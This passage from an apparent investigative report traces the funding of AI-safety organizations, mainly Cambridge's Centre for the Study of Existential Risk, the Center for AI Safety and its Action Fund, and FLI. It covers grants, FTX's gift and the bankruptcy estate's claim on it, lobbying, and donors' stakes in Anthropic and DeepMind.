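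That probably settles the matter legally. A donor who attaches no conditions gives up control of the money, and the charity may spend it on anything within its charitable purposes. FLI's purposes include reducing the risks of powerful technology, and campaigning for regulation is one way to do that. If FLI broke the limits on lobbying or spent the money on private interests, enforcement would be up to the tax authority or a state attorney general. Buterin would have no more right to enforce the rules than any other member of the public.

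He can still object that FLI did not do what it told him it would. A plan is weaker than a contract, but it is usually why the donor gives, and a charity that ignores its plans will find it harder to raise money from other donors. FLI can reply that the world changed. ChatGPT appeared a year and a half after the gift, and FLI wrote in its 2022 report that general AI, once a "vague far-future notion", had "suddenly started to come into sharp focus". Keeping to a 2021 budget after that might have served FLI's purpose badly.

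Buterin's complaint is also hard to reconcile with the worry that rich donors control the debate about AI. FLI could ignore its largest donor because he had kept no power over it. If he had been able to stop the campaigning, critics could have said that a cryptocurrency billionaire was deciding what an AI charity may say.

Buterin gave the money to FLI without conditions, and by the end of 2022 FLI had transferred most of it elsewhere. Lightcone's return classifies its entire $147.7 million as money with donor restrictions, and its only donors that year were related organizations. Unless the entry is a mistake, FLI placed restrictions on the money that went to Lightcone. The return does not describe the restrictions.

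Buterin could have kept some influence by limiting how much of his gift FLI could spend each year, as MIRI's anonymous donor and Elon Musk did with theirs. But he expected the tokens to collapse, so he had little reason to negotiate terms.

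## Who pays for Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk?

Jaan Tallinn gave CSER its first money, but two foundations with no obvious tie to the technology industry have given it far more. Unlike the American organizations, CSER is part of a university, which decides which gifts it may accept.

### Seed money and a failed European bid

Huw Price, Martin Rees and Tallinn announced the centre in November 2012, before it had premises or long-term funding. All three had other full-time jobs. Price held the Bertrand Russell chair of philosophy at Cambridge, and Rees was the Astronomer Royal. The following year, Cambridge's Centre for Research in the Arts, Social Sciences and Humanities agreed to host CSER. In a 2013 post, *Update on the establishment of Cambridge's Centre for Study of Existential Risk*, CSER's acting manager wrote that Tallinn's gift was paying for lectures, workshops,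 publicity and the staff time needed to apply for grants. It also bought part of the manager's time from the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, which studied the same risks.

That manager was Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh. In *A conversation with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on 24 April 2014*, Beckstead (2014) recorded the gift as £60,000, or about $100,000. Beckstead also worked at FHI and warned readers that he might have asked his colleague easy questions. Another figure in circulation puts Tallinn's first donation at about $200,000, but that may include later gifts. The £60,000 figure is safer because it came from Ó hÉigeartaigh, who was spending the money.

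Two more donors soon joined Tallinn. CSER named them as Matt Wage, who worked in finance and belonged to the effective altruism movement, and Victoria Elenowitz, who ran a New York group that invests in new companies. CSER didn't say how much they gave, but Ó hÉigeartaigh told Beckstead about an extra £24,000, which was probably theirs. The money allowed him to move to Cambridge and work there four days a week. Another donor, whom he did not name, had promised £50,000 a year, probably for three years, but CSER needed another £20,000 a year to fund one researcher.

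In January 2013 CSER and FHI asked the European Research Council, the EU's main funder of academic research, to pay for a five-year programme called "A New Science of Existential Risk". It would have cost around £5 million and employed a full-time director and eight or nine researchers. The bid ranked highly and passed the first two rounds but failed in the last.

### The grants that built the centre

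Ó hÉigeartaigh's more modest plan was a three-year pilot costing £1.5 million to £2 million. The Templeton World Charity Foundation, which the investor John Templeton endowed, paid for something very like it. The foundation's *Managing Extreme Technological Risk* lists a grant of $2,744,668, about £1.8 million at the time, for October 2015 to September 2018. Price directed the project, which was to draw up a rough model of how to study and manage dangerous technologies, try out parts of it and learn from the failures. Its examples included AI and biotechnology.

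Templeton World Charity Foundation called its first CSER project a successful pilot when it funded a second, led by Rees, from December 2019 to November 2022. The foundation's *A Science of Global Risk* describes plans to forecast how different dangers interact, design policies to deal with them, and find people in government and industry who would use the results. The two grants covered six of CSER's first seven years of full-scale research.

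In March 2018, the Isaac Newton Trust awarded £668,145 over five years towards CSER's salaries, according to its *Grants awarded at the March 2018 meeting* (2018). Trinity College set up the trust in 1988 to support research at Cambridge, according to the trust's *Thirty-fourth Annual Report* (2024), and Rees had been head of the college until 2012. The grant was worth about £134,000 a year, which would pay for about two people at the costs Ó hÉigeartaigh gave for FHI in 2014, £55,000 to £77,000 for each researcher.

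The Future of Life Institute (FLI) has funded CSER at least twice. The first time was in 2015, when CSER and FHI shared a £1 million grant paid for by Elon Musk and Open Philanthropy. This was the largest grant in FLI's first round, according to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* (2015). It is unclear how the two universities divided the money. The grant is the only clear case of Open Philanthropy's money reaching CSER.

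The second was a $1 million grant. Its main result, according to the Future of Life Institute's *University of Cambridge* (2023), was a five-year post for a director. CSER had wanted a full-time director since at least 2014. Matthew Connelly, a historian, took the job in July 2023, and FLI claimed that CSER could not have recruited him without FLI's support. If the whole grant went to the post, it provided $200,000 a year. The money probably came from Vitalik Buterin's gift.

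Tallinn was on FLI's board, so he had a link to both sides of that grant. Some of his own money also reached CSER through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). The EA Forum's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk* puts SFF's support at more than $200,000 by June 2022, from grant rounds in 2019 and 2021. SFF's *SFF-2019-Q4 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2019) lists Tallinn and SFF as the funders in the 2019 round.

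Most of the other names come from a note of thanks, CSER's *Fundraising Success*, which includes:

- the Hauser-Raspe Foundation, the charity of Hermann Hauser, who co-founded Acorn Computers, and his wife Pamela Raspe
- the Blavatnik Family Foundation, whose money comes from Len Blavatnik's industrial and media businesses
- the Grantham Foundation for the Protection of the Environment, which the investor Jeremy Grantham set up with his wife
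- the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), an American charity that helps university research groups

It is unclear how much any of them gave. CSER also thanked the "Future of Life Institute Fund", which may be a donor-advised fund that FLI used for its grants. The list is probably incomplete, since CSER's *Support us* thanks its benefactors "amongst others".

| Funder | Amount | Date | Purpose |
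|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | £60,000 | By 2013 | Setting up the centre |
| Matt Wage and Victoria Elenowitz | Probably £24,000 | By early 2014 | Events, publicity and fundraising |
| Unnamed donor | £50,000 a year, expected for three years | From 2014 | Part of a researcher's post |
| FLI | Share of £1 million | 2015 | AI research with Oxford |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | $2,744,668 | 2015 to 2018 | Extreme risks from technology |
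| Isaac Newton Trust | £668,145 | 2018, for five years | Salaries |
| Global Challenges Foundation | Unclear | 2019 | Two reports on how governments manage global risks |
| Templeton World Charity Foundation | Unclear | 2019 to 2022 | Forecasting and managing global risks |
| SFF | More than $200,000 | 2019 and 2021 rounds | Unclear |
| FLI | $1,000,000 | 2022 to 2023 | Mainly the director's post |
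| Hauser-Raspe, Blavatnik and Grantham foundations, BERI | Unclear | Before 2024 | Unclear |
| Academy of Medical Sciences | Unclear | Active in 2026 | Outbreaks of dangerous diseases |
| Minderoo Foundation | Unclear | Active in 2026 | Effects of lethal humidity |

### The Leverhulme money is separate

The Leverhulme Trust, a British research charity, gave its large grant for work on AI to the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, another Cambridge centre. The Trust can be mistaken for one of CSER's main funders because Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to write the proposal while he was CSER's executive director, and Price became the new centre's first director, according to the Future of Life Institute.

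The two centres have shared staff ever since. Jess Whittlestone, for example, worked on a CSER project about AI policy while she was a researcher at the Leverhulme centre, and Ó hÉigeartaigh later led a joint programme on AI. The trust has therefore probably paid for some research associated with CSER. But adding its grant to CSER's income would be a mistake, because most of the money supported work by people outside CSER.

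### What changes when the recipient is a university?

Universities receive outside money mainly as research grants and gifts. A research grant pays for a particular project, with a budget, an end date and usually reports to the funder. A gift comes with far fewer obligations, although the donor can restrict it to a purpose such as one person's salary.

The source of funding affects what a researcher costs. Oxford charged £8,000 a year for infrastructure for each researcher at FHI, on top of rent and pension contributions. Government research councils also required "full economic costing", which charges a project for its share of the university's general running costs. Ó hÉigeartaigh said that this made researchers considerably more expensive, but that FHI could usually avoid it for posts funded by philanthropists. Tallinn's money could therefore pay for more research than the same amount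 from a research council, at least at Oxford.

Private funding could also give researchers more freedom. Ó hÉigeartaigh described several FHI researchers as working under "fairly substantial constraints" from institutional funders, while Daniel Dewey, whose post was funded by a private donor, could work almost entirely on what he thought most important. FHI's institutional funders had asked it not to put its progress reports online.

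Small gifts can bring in large grants. One foundation that showed an interest in CSER in 2014 normally paid half the cost of a project, so CSER could cover the other half with private donations. The Isaac Newton Trust also usually requires matching money, mostly from outside the university. Tallinn's £60,000 is more important than its size suggests because part of it paid for the time spent on grant applications.

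The University of Cambridge employs CSER's researchers, so a donor cannot hire or dismiss them directly. CSER reports to a management board, which the economist Partha Dasgupta chaired in 2019. The university also decides whether to accept gifts. Its fundraising staff look into donors, and large or sensitive offers go to a committee that reports to the University Council, the university's main executive body.

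University control is also a risk, because administrators can stop a centre's work even if donors still want to fund it. Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising at the Future of Humanity Institute in 2020, and the institute closed in 2024.

The Cambridge University Reporter's *Research grants and contracts* shows that the Isaac Newton Trust had 43 grants at Cambridge and provided £1,133,000 in the year to July 2024, but the table does not break the money down by department.

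A freedom of information request could fill the gap. The law covers British universities, so anyone in the world may ask Cambridge for CSER's income by funder and year. The university normally has 20 working days to reply. It can refuse a request that would take more than about 18 hours of staff time, and it can withhold personal data, information given in confidence, and material whose release would damage commercial interests. A requester would probably get the foundations' amounts, and perhaps parts of the gift agreements, but not the name of a private donor who had asked to remain anonymous. MIRI, FLI and the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) don't have to answer such requests.

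### How does the mix compare with the American organizations?

The donations with known amounts and donors total about £3.5 million. They came from Tallinn, SFF, the Isaac Newton Trust, Templeton (its first grant) and FLI (its second). Technology and cryptocurrency fortunes supplied about 29 percent of that total. If CSER also received all of the £1 million it shared with Oxford, their share rises to 45 percent. Counting Templeton's second grant would lower both percentages, while counting money from Hauser-Raspe and BERI would probably raise them.

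Even the higher figure is far below the share at MIRI and FLI, which have received nearly all their money since 2015 from people who got rich from software or cryptocurrency. CAIS's largest known grants come from the same circle. Gifts from Tallinn and SFF together make up only about 6 percent of CSER's £3.5 million.

Public bodies have given CSER very little directly. The failed European bid was the most serious attempt to change that. British taxpayers have helped indirectly, through the university posts of people such as Price, who began working at Cambridge a year before CSER existed.

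CSER has also helped Cambridge to compete for public money. Britain periodically assesses its universities' research and uses the results to divide up government funding. The University of Cambridge's *Existential Risk* (2021), a submission to that exercise, credited CSER with influencing government policy, OpenAI's approach to publishing research and several other organizations, including FLI. The supporting evidence included a testimonial from FLI's president, who was not a disinterested source because FLI had been funding CSER since 2015.

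Because CSER does not work only on AI, counting all its money as funding for warnings about AI would exaggerate the total.

### CSER in 2025 and 2026

CSER now belongs to Cambridge's Institute for Technology and Humanity, which opened in 2023 and also houses the Leverhulme centre. The two remain separate centres.

The grants that paid for CSER's growth have run out. Templeton's second project was due to end in November 2022, and the Isaac Newton Trust's five years of salary support ended in about 2023. The University of Cambridge's *Currently Active Grants in AHSS*, a sample of current grants in the humanities and social sciences, includes two for CSER researchers, neither for work on AI. Charlotte Hammer has a grant from the Academy of Medical Sciences, a British charity that distributes some government money, for work on outbreaks of dangerous diseases. Constantin Arnsheidt has one from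 the Minderoo Foundation, which the Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded with Nicola Forrest, to study how lethal humidity could set off further disasters.

Other grants may be missing from the sample, and gifts would not normally appear on a list of research grants. Hammer also holds an assistant professorship, according to the Centre for Science and Policy's *Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER)*, so at least one CSER researcher has a more senior post than the temporary research jobs CSER began with. It is unclear whether CSER's total budget rose or fell in 2025 and 2026, or whether it had to cut staff. FLI's five years of funding for the director's post end in mid-2028.

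## Who pays for the Center for AI Safety?

The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) raised $6.7 million in 2022, its first year. The Future of Life Institute took more than three years to raise as much. Nearly all of CAIS's money that year probably came from FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange that went bankrupt in November. Open Philanthropy then became the main donor, but made its last grant to CAIS within a year.

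### Where did the first $6.7 million come from?

Dan Hendrycks and Oliver Zhang formed CAIS in April 2022. By December it had five employees, according to Intellispect's *Center For Artificial Intelligence Safety Inc*, which copies CAIS's tax return. Hendrycks earned $119,465 as president, and Zhang worked five unpaid hours a week as treasurer. CAIS ran a workshop at NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, and a contest to detect trojans, hidden flaws that make an AI model misbehave when it receives a secret signal. It also started a fellowship for philosophers. It received $6,658,500 in contributions and spent $816,760, about an eighth of that amount.

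The return does not list the donors. FTX's lawyers say the exchange paid CAIS at least $6.5 million in 2022, and Open Philanthropy awarded it $5,160,000 that November. Together, these come to about $11.7 million, so CAIS can't have counted both as income that year.

CAIS's first-year contributions almost certainly did not include the $5,160,000 Open Philanthropy grant. Grantable's *Center for AI Safety Inc*, which collects grants from funders' tax returns, lists it as a 2023 payment from Good Ventures. If the grant was not included, FTX supplied about 98 percent of the first-year contributions, and all other donors together gave no more than $158,500.

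CAIS still had $5.9 million in cash at the end of December, seven weeks after FTX's bankruptcy. Its liabilities were only $100,114, so it had not recorded a debt to FTX's creditors.

| Year | Income | Spending | Total assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $6,660,060 | $816,760 | $5.9 million |
| 2023 | At least $10.7 million | Probably $7 million or more | About $9.6 million |
| 2024 | $10,235,085 | About $7.2 million | $12.6 million |

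Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety*, which cites ProPublica, gives the 2024 income. Impala's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives the spending, and Lucidodata's *Center for AI Safety Inc* gives the assets. The 2023 row is an estimate. Funders reported giving CAIS $10.7 million that year. CAIS took in about $3 million more than it spent in 2024, so its assets were probably near $9.6 million at the start of 2024, $3.7 million more than at the end of 2022. It must have spent the other $7 million during 2023.

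Part of that money paid for computing. CAIS gives researchers outside the AI companies free time on a cluster of 256 A100 chips, which Nvidia makes for training and running AI models. Impala credits the cluster with supporting 63 projects and more than 200 researchers in 2023. In CAIS's surveys, 70 percent of users said their projects would not have been possible at the same scale without it, though users of a free service have a reason to praise it.

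### FTX's gift and the claim for its return

Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded FTX in 2019, had taken up effective altruism as a student and said he wanted to get rich to give the money away. In February 2022 the exchange's charitable arm, the FTX Foundation, opened the Future Fund, which planned to spend at least $100 million that year on protecting humanity's long-term future. AI risk was one of its main focuses. Nick Beckstead, who in 2014 had interviewed Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh about CSER's finances, headed the fund.

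FTX paid CAIS $6.5 million between May and September 2022, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. FTX also had a $500 million stake in Anthropic, which prosecutors allege it bought with customers' money, according to Forkast.

In early November, reports about the finances of Alameda Research, Bankman-Fried's trading firm and a small donor to MIRI, frightened FTX's customers into withdrawing their money. FTX could not pay them all because it had let Alameda use their deposits. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November and warned that the fund would probably not honour many of its promised grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. Molly White, who writes a newsletter about the cryptocurrency industry, reports that more than $370 million left FTX's accounts that day in an apparent hack. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud a year later, and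 he received a 25-year sentence.

New managers took over FTX and began to collect whatever they could for its creditors. A bankrupt company's estate consists of everything the company owns, including any right to get money back from others. Federal law lets the estate recover payments that the company made in the two years before it went bankrupt if it made them to cheat its creditors, and state laws often allow four years. The estate doesn't have to prove bad intent if the company was already insolvent (unable to cover its debts) and received less than fair value for the payment.

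A gift is easy to challenge under this rule because the donor gets nothing back that creditors could sell. Suppose a man owes $100, has $60 and gives the $60 to his church. His creditors have in effect paid for the gift, and the law lets them ask for it back even if the church knew nothing about his debts. A recipient who acted in good faith may keep the money only to the extent that they gave something of value in exchange. Congress gave charities extra protection in 1998, but only for gifts from individuals, so that protection would not cover a gift from a company.

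If FTX was insolvent by the summer of 2022, its estate could demand the full $6.5 million from CAIS without accusing it of any wrongdoing. Charities can fairly object that they spend gifts on salaries and rent and can't plan if a donor's later failure may cancel a gift. This objection was weaker for CAIS than for most charities because it had spent little of the money when FTX collapsed.

The estate first asked CAIS to account for the payments voluntarily. crypto.news mentions a phone call in August 2023 and emails in early October, after which FTX complained that CAIS had not responded properly. On 25 October the estate asked the bankruptcy court in Delaware for permission to subpoena CAIS, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). It wanted records of the payments and any contracts between CAIS and FTX. If a contract had required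 CAIS to do work in return for the money, CAIS could argue that FTX had received fair value.

The motion was a request for information, and the estate had not yet sued for the money. Nover wrote in *Hard Numbers* that FTX's new leadership was still looking into whether it could get the gift back.

It is unclear how the claim ended. The estate normally had until November 2024, two years after the bankruptcy, to sue. Effective Ventures, another recipient and the charity that then housed the Centre for Effective Altruism, agreed to return about $26.8 million, everything it had received from FTX in 2022. The Alignment Research Center, which works on controlling advanced AI, said it would return its $1.25 million because the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. These examples make it more likely that CAIS repaid at least part of its gift, but they don't prove it.

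CAIS probably did not repay the full amount in 2024, because that would have left only about $0.7 million of the year's spending for everything else, and its four highest salaries came to $894,000. It could more easily have done so in 2023, when it spent at least $7 million, but the cluster and a growing staff would have used much of that. CAIS's 2023 tax return breaks down its spending, so that return is the best place to look for evidence of a settlement.

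### Open Philanthropy's twelve months

Open Philanthropy's first grant came in the month FTX collapsed, and three more followed by the next October.

| Date | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | $5,160,000 | General support |
| February 2023 | $1,433,000 | The philosophy fellowship, a workshop and prizes for competitions at NeurIPS |
| April 2023 | $4,025,729 | General support |
| October 2023 | $1,866,559 | General support, as an "exit grant" |
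| Total | $12,485,288 | |

Open Philanthropy's *Center for AI Safety* (2022) does not mention FTX, so it is unclear whether the first grant was meant to rescue CAIS. The grant was enough to keep CAIS running for years at its 2022 size, even if CAIS had to return the FTX money.

CAIS published its statement on extinction in May 2023. Longterm Wiki's *CAIS (Center for AI Safety)* reports more than 350 signatures. In the six months before the statement, Open Philanthropy had awarded CAIS $10.6 million, about 13 times what CAIS spent in 2022. The statement probably cost very little, since it was one sentence and a list of names, but the money paid for an organization that could spend its time persuading famous people to sign.

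Open Philanthropy knew before the statement that CAIS was interested in more than research. In November 2022 it described CAIS's work as technical research and field-building, meaning recruiting and training more people to work on AI safety. Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety* (2023), the record of the April grant, adds "advocacy" to that description. This gives some support to critics who say that Open Philanthropy's money paid for campaigning, but the grant page does not mention a statement, and general support lets the charity decide how to spend the money.

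In October 2023 Open Philanthropy announced an exit grant to CAIS, a last payment that gives a charity time to find other donors. Open Philanthropy estimated in *Center for AI Safety* (2023) that the grant would provide about a year of operating support, but did not explain there why it was ending its support. CAIS spent almost four times the grant in 2024, so either the estimate covered only part of CAIS's costs or CAIS grew more than Open Philanthropy expected.

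Some of this money may appear twice in databases of CAIS's funders. Grantable lists only two payments from Good Ventures, the $5,160,000 and the $4,025,729, but it also lists $1,455,200 from the Silicon Valley Community Foundation in 2023. That is $200 more than the sum of Open Philanthropy's $1,433,000 grant for philosophers and prizes and the $22,000 that Jaan Tallinn gave through the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) in the first half of 2023. The extra $200 could be a small gift from someone else. If the near match isn't a coincidence, the community foundation was only passing on money from donors who had already announced it.

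### Jaan Tallinn's money

Tallinn became CAIS's largest known continuing donor after Open Philanthropy left. He gives to both CAIS and the CAIS Action Fund, a separate organization that campaigns for laws on AI. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists these awards from him:

| Year | CAIS | CAIS Action Fund |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $931,000 | $420,000 |
| 2024 | $2,446,000 | $2,621,000 |
| 2025 | $289,000 | $772,000 |
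| 2026 | $135,000, plus up to $357,000 in matching funds | None listed |
| Total without matching funds | $3,801,000 | $3,813,000 |

Nearly all of this is general support. The exception is $300,000 in 2024 for research useful to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US agency that controls exports of advanced computer chips.

Tallinn made $2.3 million of the 2024 awards through an SFF committee separate from the S-process. The two organizations received $2,767,000 through the S-process that year, more than 50 times MIRI's $54,000.

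In a 2024 round for research on chips with built-in controls on how people can use them, CAIS received $21,000 from FLI and $1,000 from Blake Borgeson, who had also supported MIRI. FLI's share probably came from Vitalik Buterin's Shiba Inu gift. FLI's grant was small, but it means that three of the four organizations have received money from FLI.

### The Action Fund and its lobbying

CAIS set up the Action Fund in July 2023, two months after the extinction statement. The fund is a social welfare organization under section 501(c)(4) of the tax code, while CAIS is a charity under section 501(c)(3). Unlike a charity, a social welfare organization may lobby without limit, as long as the lobbying serves its stated purpose. Its American donors cannot deduct their gifts as charitable contributions, and it does not have to give the IRS their names.

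Intellispect's *Center For Ai Safety Action Fund Inc* shows that the Action Fund started small, raising $718,870 in 2023 and spending $139,139. Its only full-time director, Varun Krovi, earned $80,208, and Hendrycks was its unpaid president. None of its income came from related organizations, so CAIS passed on none of its charitable donations that year. If Tallinn's $420,000 arrived before the end of December, he supplied 58 percent of the Action Fund's first income.

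The Action Fund registered to lobby Congress with its own staff from September 2023, and it paid nothing to outside lobbying firms that year. Its total spending in 2023, on lobbying and everything else, was less than $140,000, which is very little by Washington standards.

The Action Fund's best-known campaign was for SB 1047, a California bill that would have required the developers of the largest AI models to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The Action Fund co-sponsored the bill, which in California usually means that an outside group helps draft a bill and then campaigns for it. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024.

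Tallinn's awards to the Action Fund that year were more than three times its total income in 2023. Some of the money may have come too late for the campaign, and none of the awards mentions SB 1047. Still, he was the Action Fund's largest known donor in the year of its biggest legislative fight. He also held an early investment in Anthropic at the time. The bill would have put new duties on Anthropic and other companies, so the investment gave him an obvious reason to oppose it. Critics who think safety rules protect the leading companies would say it gave him a reason to support the bill.

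It is unclear how much the Action Fund has spent on lobbying since 2023. Groups that lobby Congress with their own staff have to file quarterly estimates of their lobbying costs, so the federal figures are public. Work on state bills such as SB 1047 falls under state disclosure rules instead.

### Companies, universities and donor-advised funds

CAIS earned nothing from selling services in 2022. Its later income includes several payments for particular projects, all of which Grantable dates to 2024:

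- $360,869 from Georgetown University, as a subaward
- $333,333 from OpenAI's nonprofit, for "Research to ensure AI Safety"
- $190,000 from Manifold for Charity, for "Removing Hazardous Knowledge from AIs"

A subaward is a share of a larger grant that the main recipient passes to a partner. The Georgetown money could have come originally from a government agency, which would make it the only public money on CAIS's list. Manifold for Charity runs Manifund, a website where donors choose projects to support. Its grant was for work on stripping AI models of information that could help someone build a weapon.

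The OpenAI payment is the clearest case of an AI company's money reaching CAIS, although it came from the nonprofit that controls the company and made up only 3 percent of CAIS's income in 2024. The amount is a third of $1 million, so it may be one instalment of a three-year grant. The payment arrived at least seven months after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed the extinction statement, so it can't have paid for the statement. CAIS could still have a reason to avoid offending a funder whose products it tests.

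CAIS also works with companies on benchmarks, which are standard tests for comparing AI models. CAIS and Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, produced Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions from academic experts. Scale sponsored prizes, but these went to the people who wrote the best questions, not to CAIS. Longterm Wiki reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have adopted some of CAIS's benchmarks, but companies can use public tests without paying.

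Unlike foundations, companies do not have to publish their gifts or contracts. If Scale or an AI developer paid CAIS directly, the payment would appear in CAIS's accounts, probably without the company's name. Hendrycks has advised AI companies, but his personal fees would not count as CAIS's income.

Much of the remaining money came through donor-advised funds. The Silicon Valley Community Foundation gave another $1,050,540 in 2024, Vanguard Charitable gave $216,000 and Daffy gave $50,000. Impala also lists the National Philanthropic Trust as a major funder. The donors behind these gifts are anonymous, and one or two of them could also fund CAIS under another name.

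Funders' tax returns account for $2.3 million of the $10.2 million CAIS received in 2024. Tallinn's awards add another $2.4 million, and Open Philanthropy's exit grant may add $1.9 million. Even if none of these sums overlap, about $3.6 million came from donors not listed in any of these sources.

### CAIS since 2024

By 2024, CAIS no longer relied on one donor. Impala found that no funder supplied half of CAIS's revenue that year. FTX had probably supplied almost all its revenue in 2022, and Open Philanthropy most of the known money in 2023. CAIS had also become a much larger employer, and its executive director earned $321,000, according to Lucidodata.

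Tallinn's awards to CAIS and the Action Fund have since fallen, from $5.1 million in 2024 to $1.1 million in 2025. In 2026 they can't exceed $492,000, and most of that depends on CAIS raising money from other people. The full $492,000 would cover about 25 days of CAIS's spending at its 2024 rate.

Tallinn did not cut back on AI safety as a whole. In the 2026 round he gave $1,017,000 to PauseAI Global, which organizes protests for a halt to advanced AI, and offered METR, a group that measures what AI systems can do, $775,000 plus up to $1,426,000 in matching funds. The recommenders may have rated CAIS's application lower, or decided it needed less help because it had large reserves.

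Dustin Moskovitz also gave money in that round and supported dozens of the same applicants as Tallinn, but not CAIS. He and his wife had paid for Open Philanthropy's $12.5 million in grants to CAIS. There is no sign that he has given to CAIS again, though he did return to MIRI with his $10 million gift.

CAIS's tax return for 2025 may not be due until November 2026, so its current budget is unclear. Longterm Wiki puts it at about $5 million a year, which is less than CAIS spent in 2024. That could be an old figure or a sign of cuts. Without new money, CAIS's assets at the end of 2024 would have lasted about 21 months at that year's rate of spending, or until roughly September 2026.

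## How much of the money is tied to AI companies?

AI companies have given the four organizations almost nothing directly. The only payment on record is the $333,333 that OpenAI's nonprofit gave the Center for AI Safety (CAIS). People who own or once owned part of an AI company have given much more. Most of them had already made their fortunes elsewhere, and several began giving before they bought the shares.

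The ties differ a lot between the organizations. About four-fifths of the money CAIS took in from 2022 to 2024 came from donors who held shares in Anthropic at the time. At the Future of Life Institute (FLI), at most 3 percent of the money is linked to AI labs. But Jaan Tallinn, one of its five directors, has a stake in Anthropic that Forbes values at more than $15 billion.

### Tallinn's shares in DeepMind and Anthropic

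Tallinn says in *I invest in AI. It's the biggest risk to humanity* that he invested in the London AI company DeepMind in 2011. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Jaan Tallinn* page also describes him as a former director of the company. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Tallinn was one of its owners when he gave CSER its first money. His earliest recorded gift to MIRI, in a matching drive that ended in January 2011, came before the investment or at about the same time.

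He says he invested in AI companies to have "a voice of concern from the inside". At DeepMind he took part in the talks that led Google to promise an ethics board as a condition of the sale, but the plan failed.

When Dario Amodei left OpenAI to start Anthropic, Tallinn contacted him immediately. In 2021 Tallinn led the company's first large funding round, which raised $124 million. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI's hottest startups* reports that he turned down a board seat and argued for giving it to Luke Muehlhauser, a former executive director of MIRI who had moved to Open Philanthropy. Tallinn was uneasy about the investment because even a careful new company would add to the competition.

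According to CzechCrunch's *Dlouhé roky upozorňuje, že AI zničí lidstvo*, which cites Forbes, he invested again in 2022 and put in about $60 million altogether through his firm, Metaplanet. Forbes estimates that he now owns 1.15 percent of Anthropic. That stake was worth $15.6 billion, about 260 times what he paid, at the company's November 2026 initial public offering price of $83 a share.

These are estimates because his exact holding is not public, according to NDTV Profit's *This 'AI Doomer' Warned Of Threat To Humanity*. Sources also disagree about Anthropic's value in the 2021 round. CzechCrunch gives $623 million, while NDTV Profit cites $461 million from PitchBook, a financial data company. At the lower value, the same investment would have bought a larger share.

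Kahn (2020), in *He's worried A.I. may destroy humanity*, also called Tallinn an early backer of OpenAI. Semafor, which later interviewed Tallinn, reports that he offered to fund OpenAI's safety research but never put money into it. Semafor's account is more specific and probably right.

Almost none of Tallinn's giving so far can have come from Anthropic profits. He told Kahn in 2020 that he kept most of his wealth in cryptocurrency. The Estonian business paper Äripäev's *Jaan Tallinna rahaga AI-firma väärtus kasvas 183 miljardini* (2025) put his fortune at €474 million in 2024, and its *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) put it at €15.5 billion after the IPO. Early shareholders agreed to a lock-up, so he can't sell his shares for several months after the IPO. He might have sold a few privately before the IPO, but he didn't need to. ERR's *WSJ kirjutab Jaan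 Tallinna teekonnast tehisintellekti ohtude eest hoiatamisel* reports that his own list of gifts to AI safety adds up to about $170 million. The known awards to the four organizations come to less than a tenth of that.

A donor who owns 1 percent of Anthropic has a reason to care about its share price even if he funds his gifts with money he made from Skype.

### What the other donors owned, and when

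| Donor | Ties to AI companies | Gifts before the tie | Gifts during or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jaan Tallinn | DeepMind, 2011 to 2014; Anthropic since 2021 | Probably the MIRI drive of 2010 to 2011 | CSER's first money; all recorded gifts to CAIS |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Anthropic, 2021 to 2025 | $14.8 million to MIRI; $1.9 million to FLI | $12.5 million to CAIS; $10 million to MIRI |
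| FTX | Anthropic, from 2022 until after its bankruptcy | Perhaps Alameda's $132,226 to MIRI | At least $6.5 million to CAIS |
| Peter Thiel | DeepMind, from soon after its founding in 2010 | MIRI, from 2005 | MIRI, until 2015 |
| Elon Musk | DeepMind until 2014; OpenAI, 2015 to 2018; xAI since 2023 | Pledge to FLI, 11 months before OpenAI | Probably later instalments of the pledge |

Moskovitz joined Anthropic's first large round in 2021, after Open Philanthropy had made its last general grant to MIRI. A spokesperson told the New York Times that he and Tuna had moved their Anthropic stake into an undisclosed nonprofit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*. Moskovitz gave MIRI $10 million a few months later. Open Philanthropy made its four grants to CAIS while the couple still owned the shares.

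They had an earlier connection with OpenAI through their foundation, Good Ventures, which in 2017 began giving it $30 million over three years, according to News 24's *Dustin Moskovitz d’Asana est optimiste sur l’IA mais préoccupé par les risques*. That is about twice what Open Philanthropy had given MIRI by the end of 2020. The grant brought the couple no shares because OpenAI was then a nonprofit, but Open Philanthropy hoped to influence OpenAI's approach to safety.

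Holden Karnofsky, then head of Open Philanthropy, sat on OpenAI's board from 2017 to 2021, according to Fortune (2025). He was therefore an OpenAI director for most of the time when Open Philanthropy was MIRI's main funder. He later joined Anthropic, where his wife, Daniela Amodei, is president and a co-founder.

FTX bought $500 million of Anthropic shares in 2022, the same year it gave money to CAIS. Its bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for $884 million to repay customers. The gift to CAIS can't have come from profit on the shares, since FTX still held them when it collapsed.

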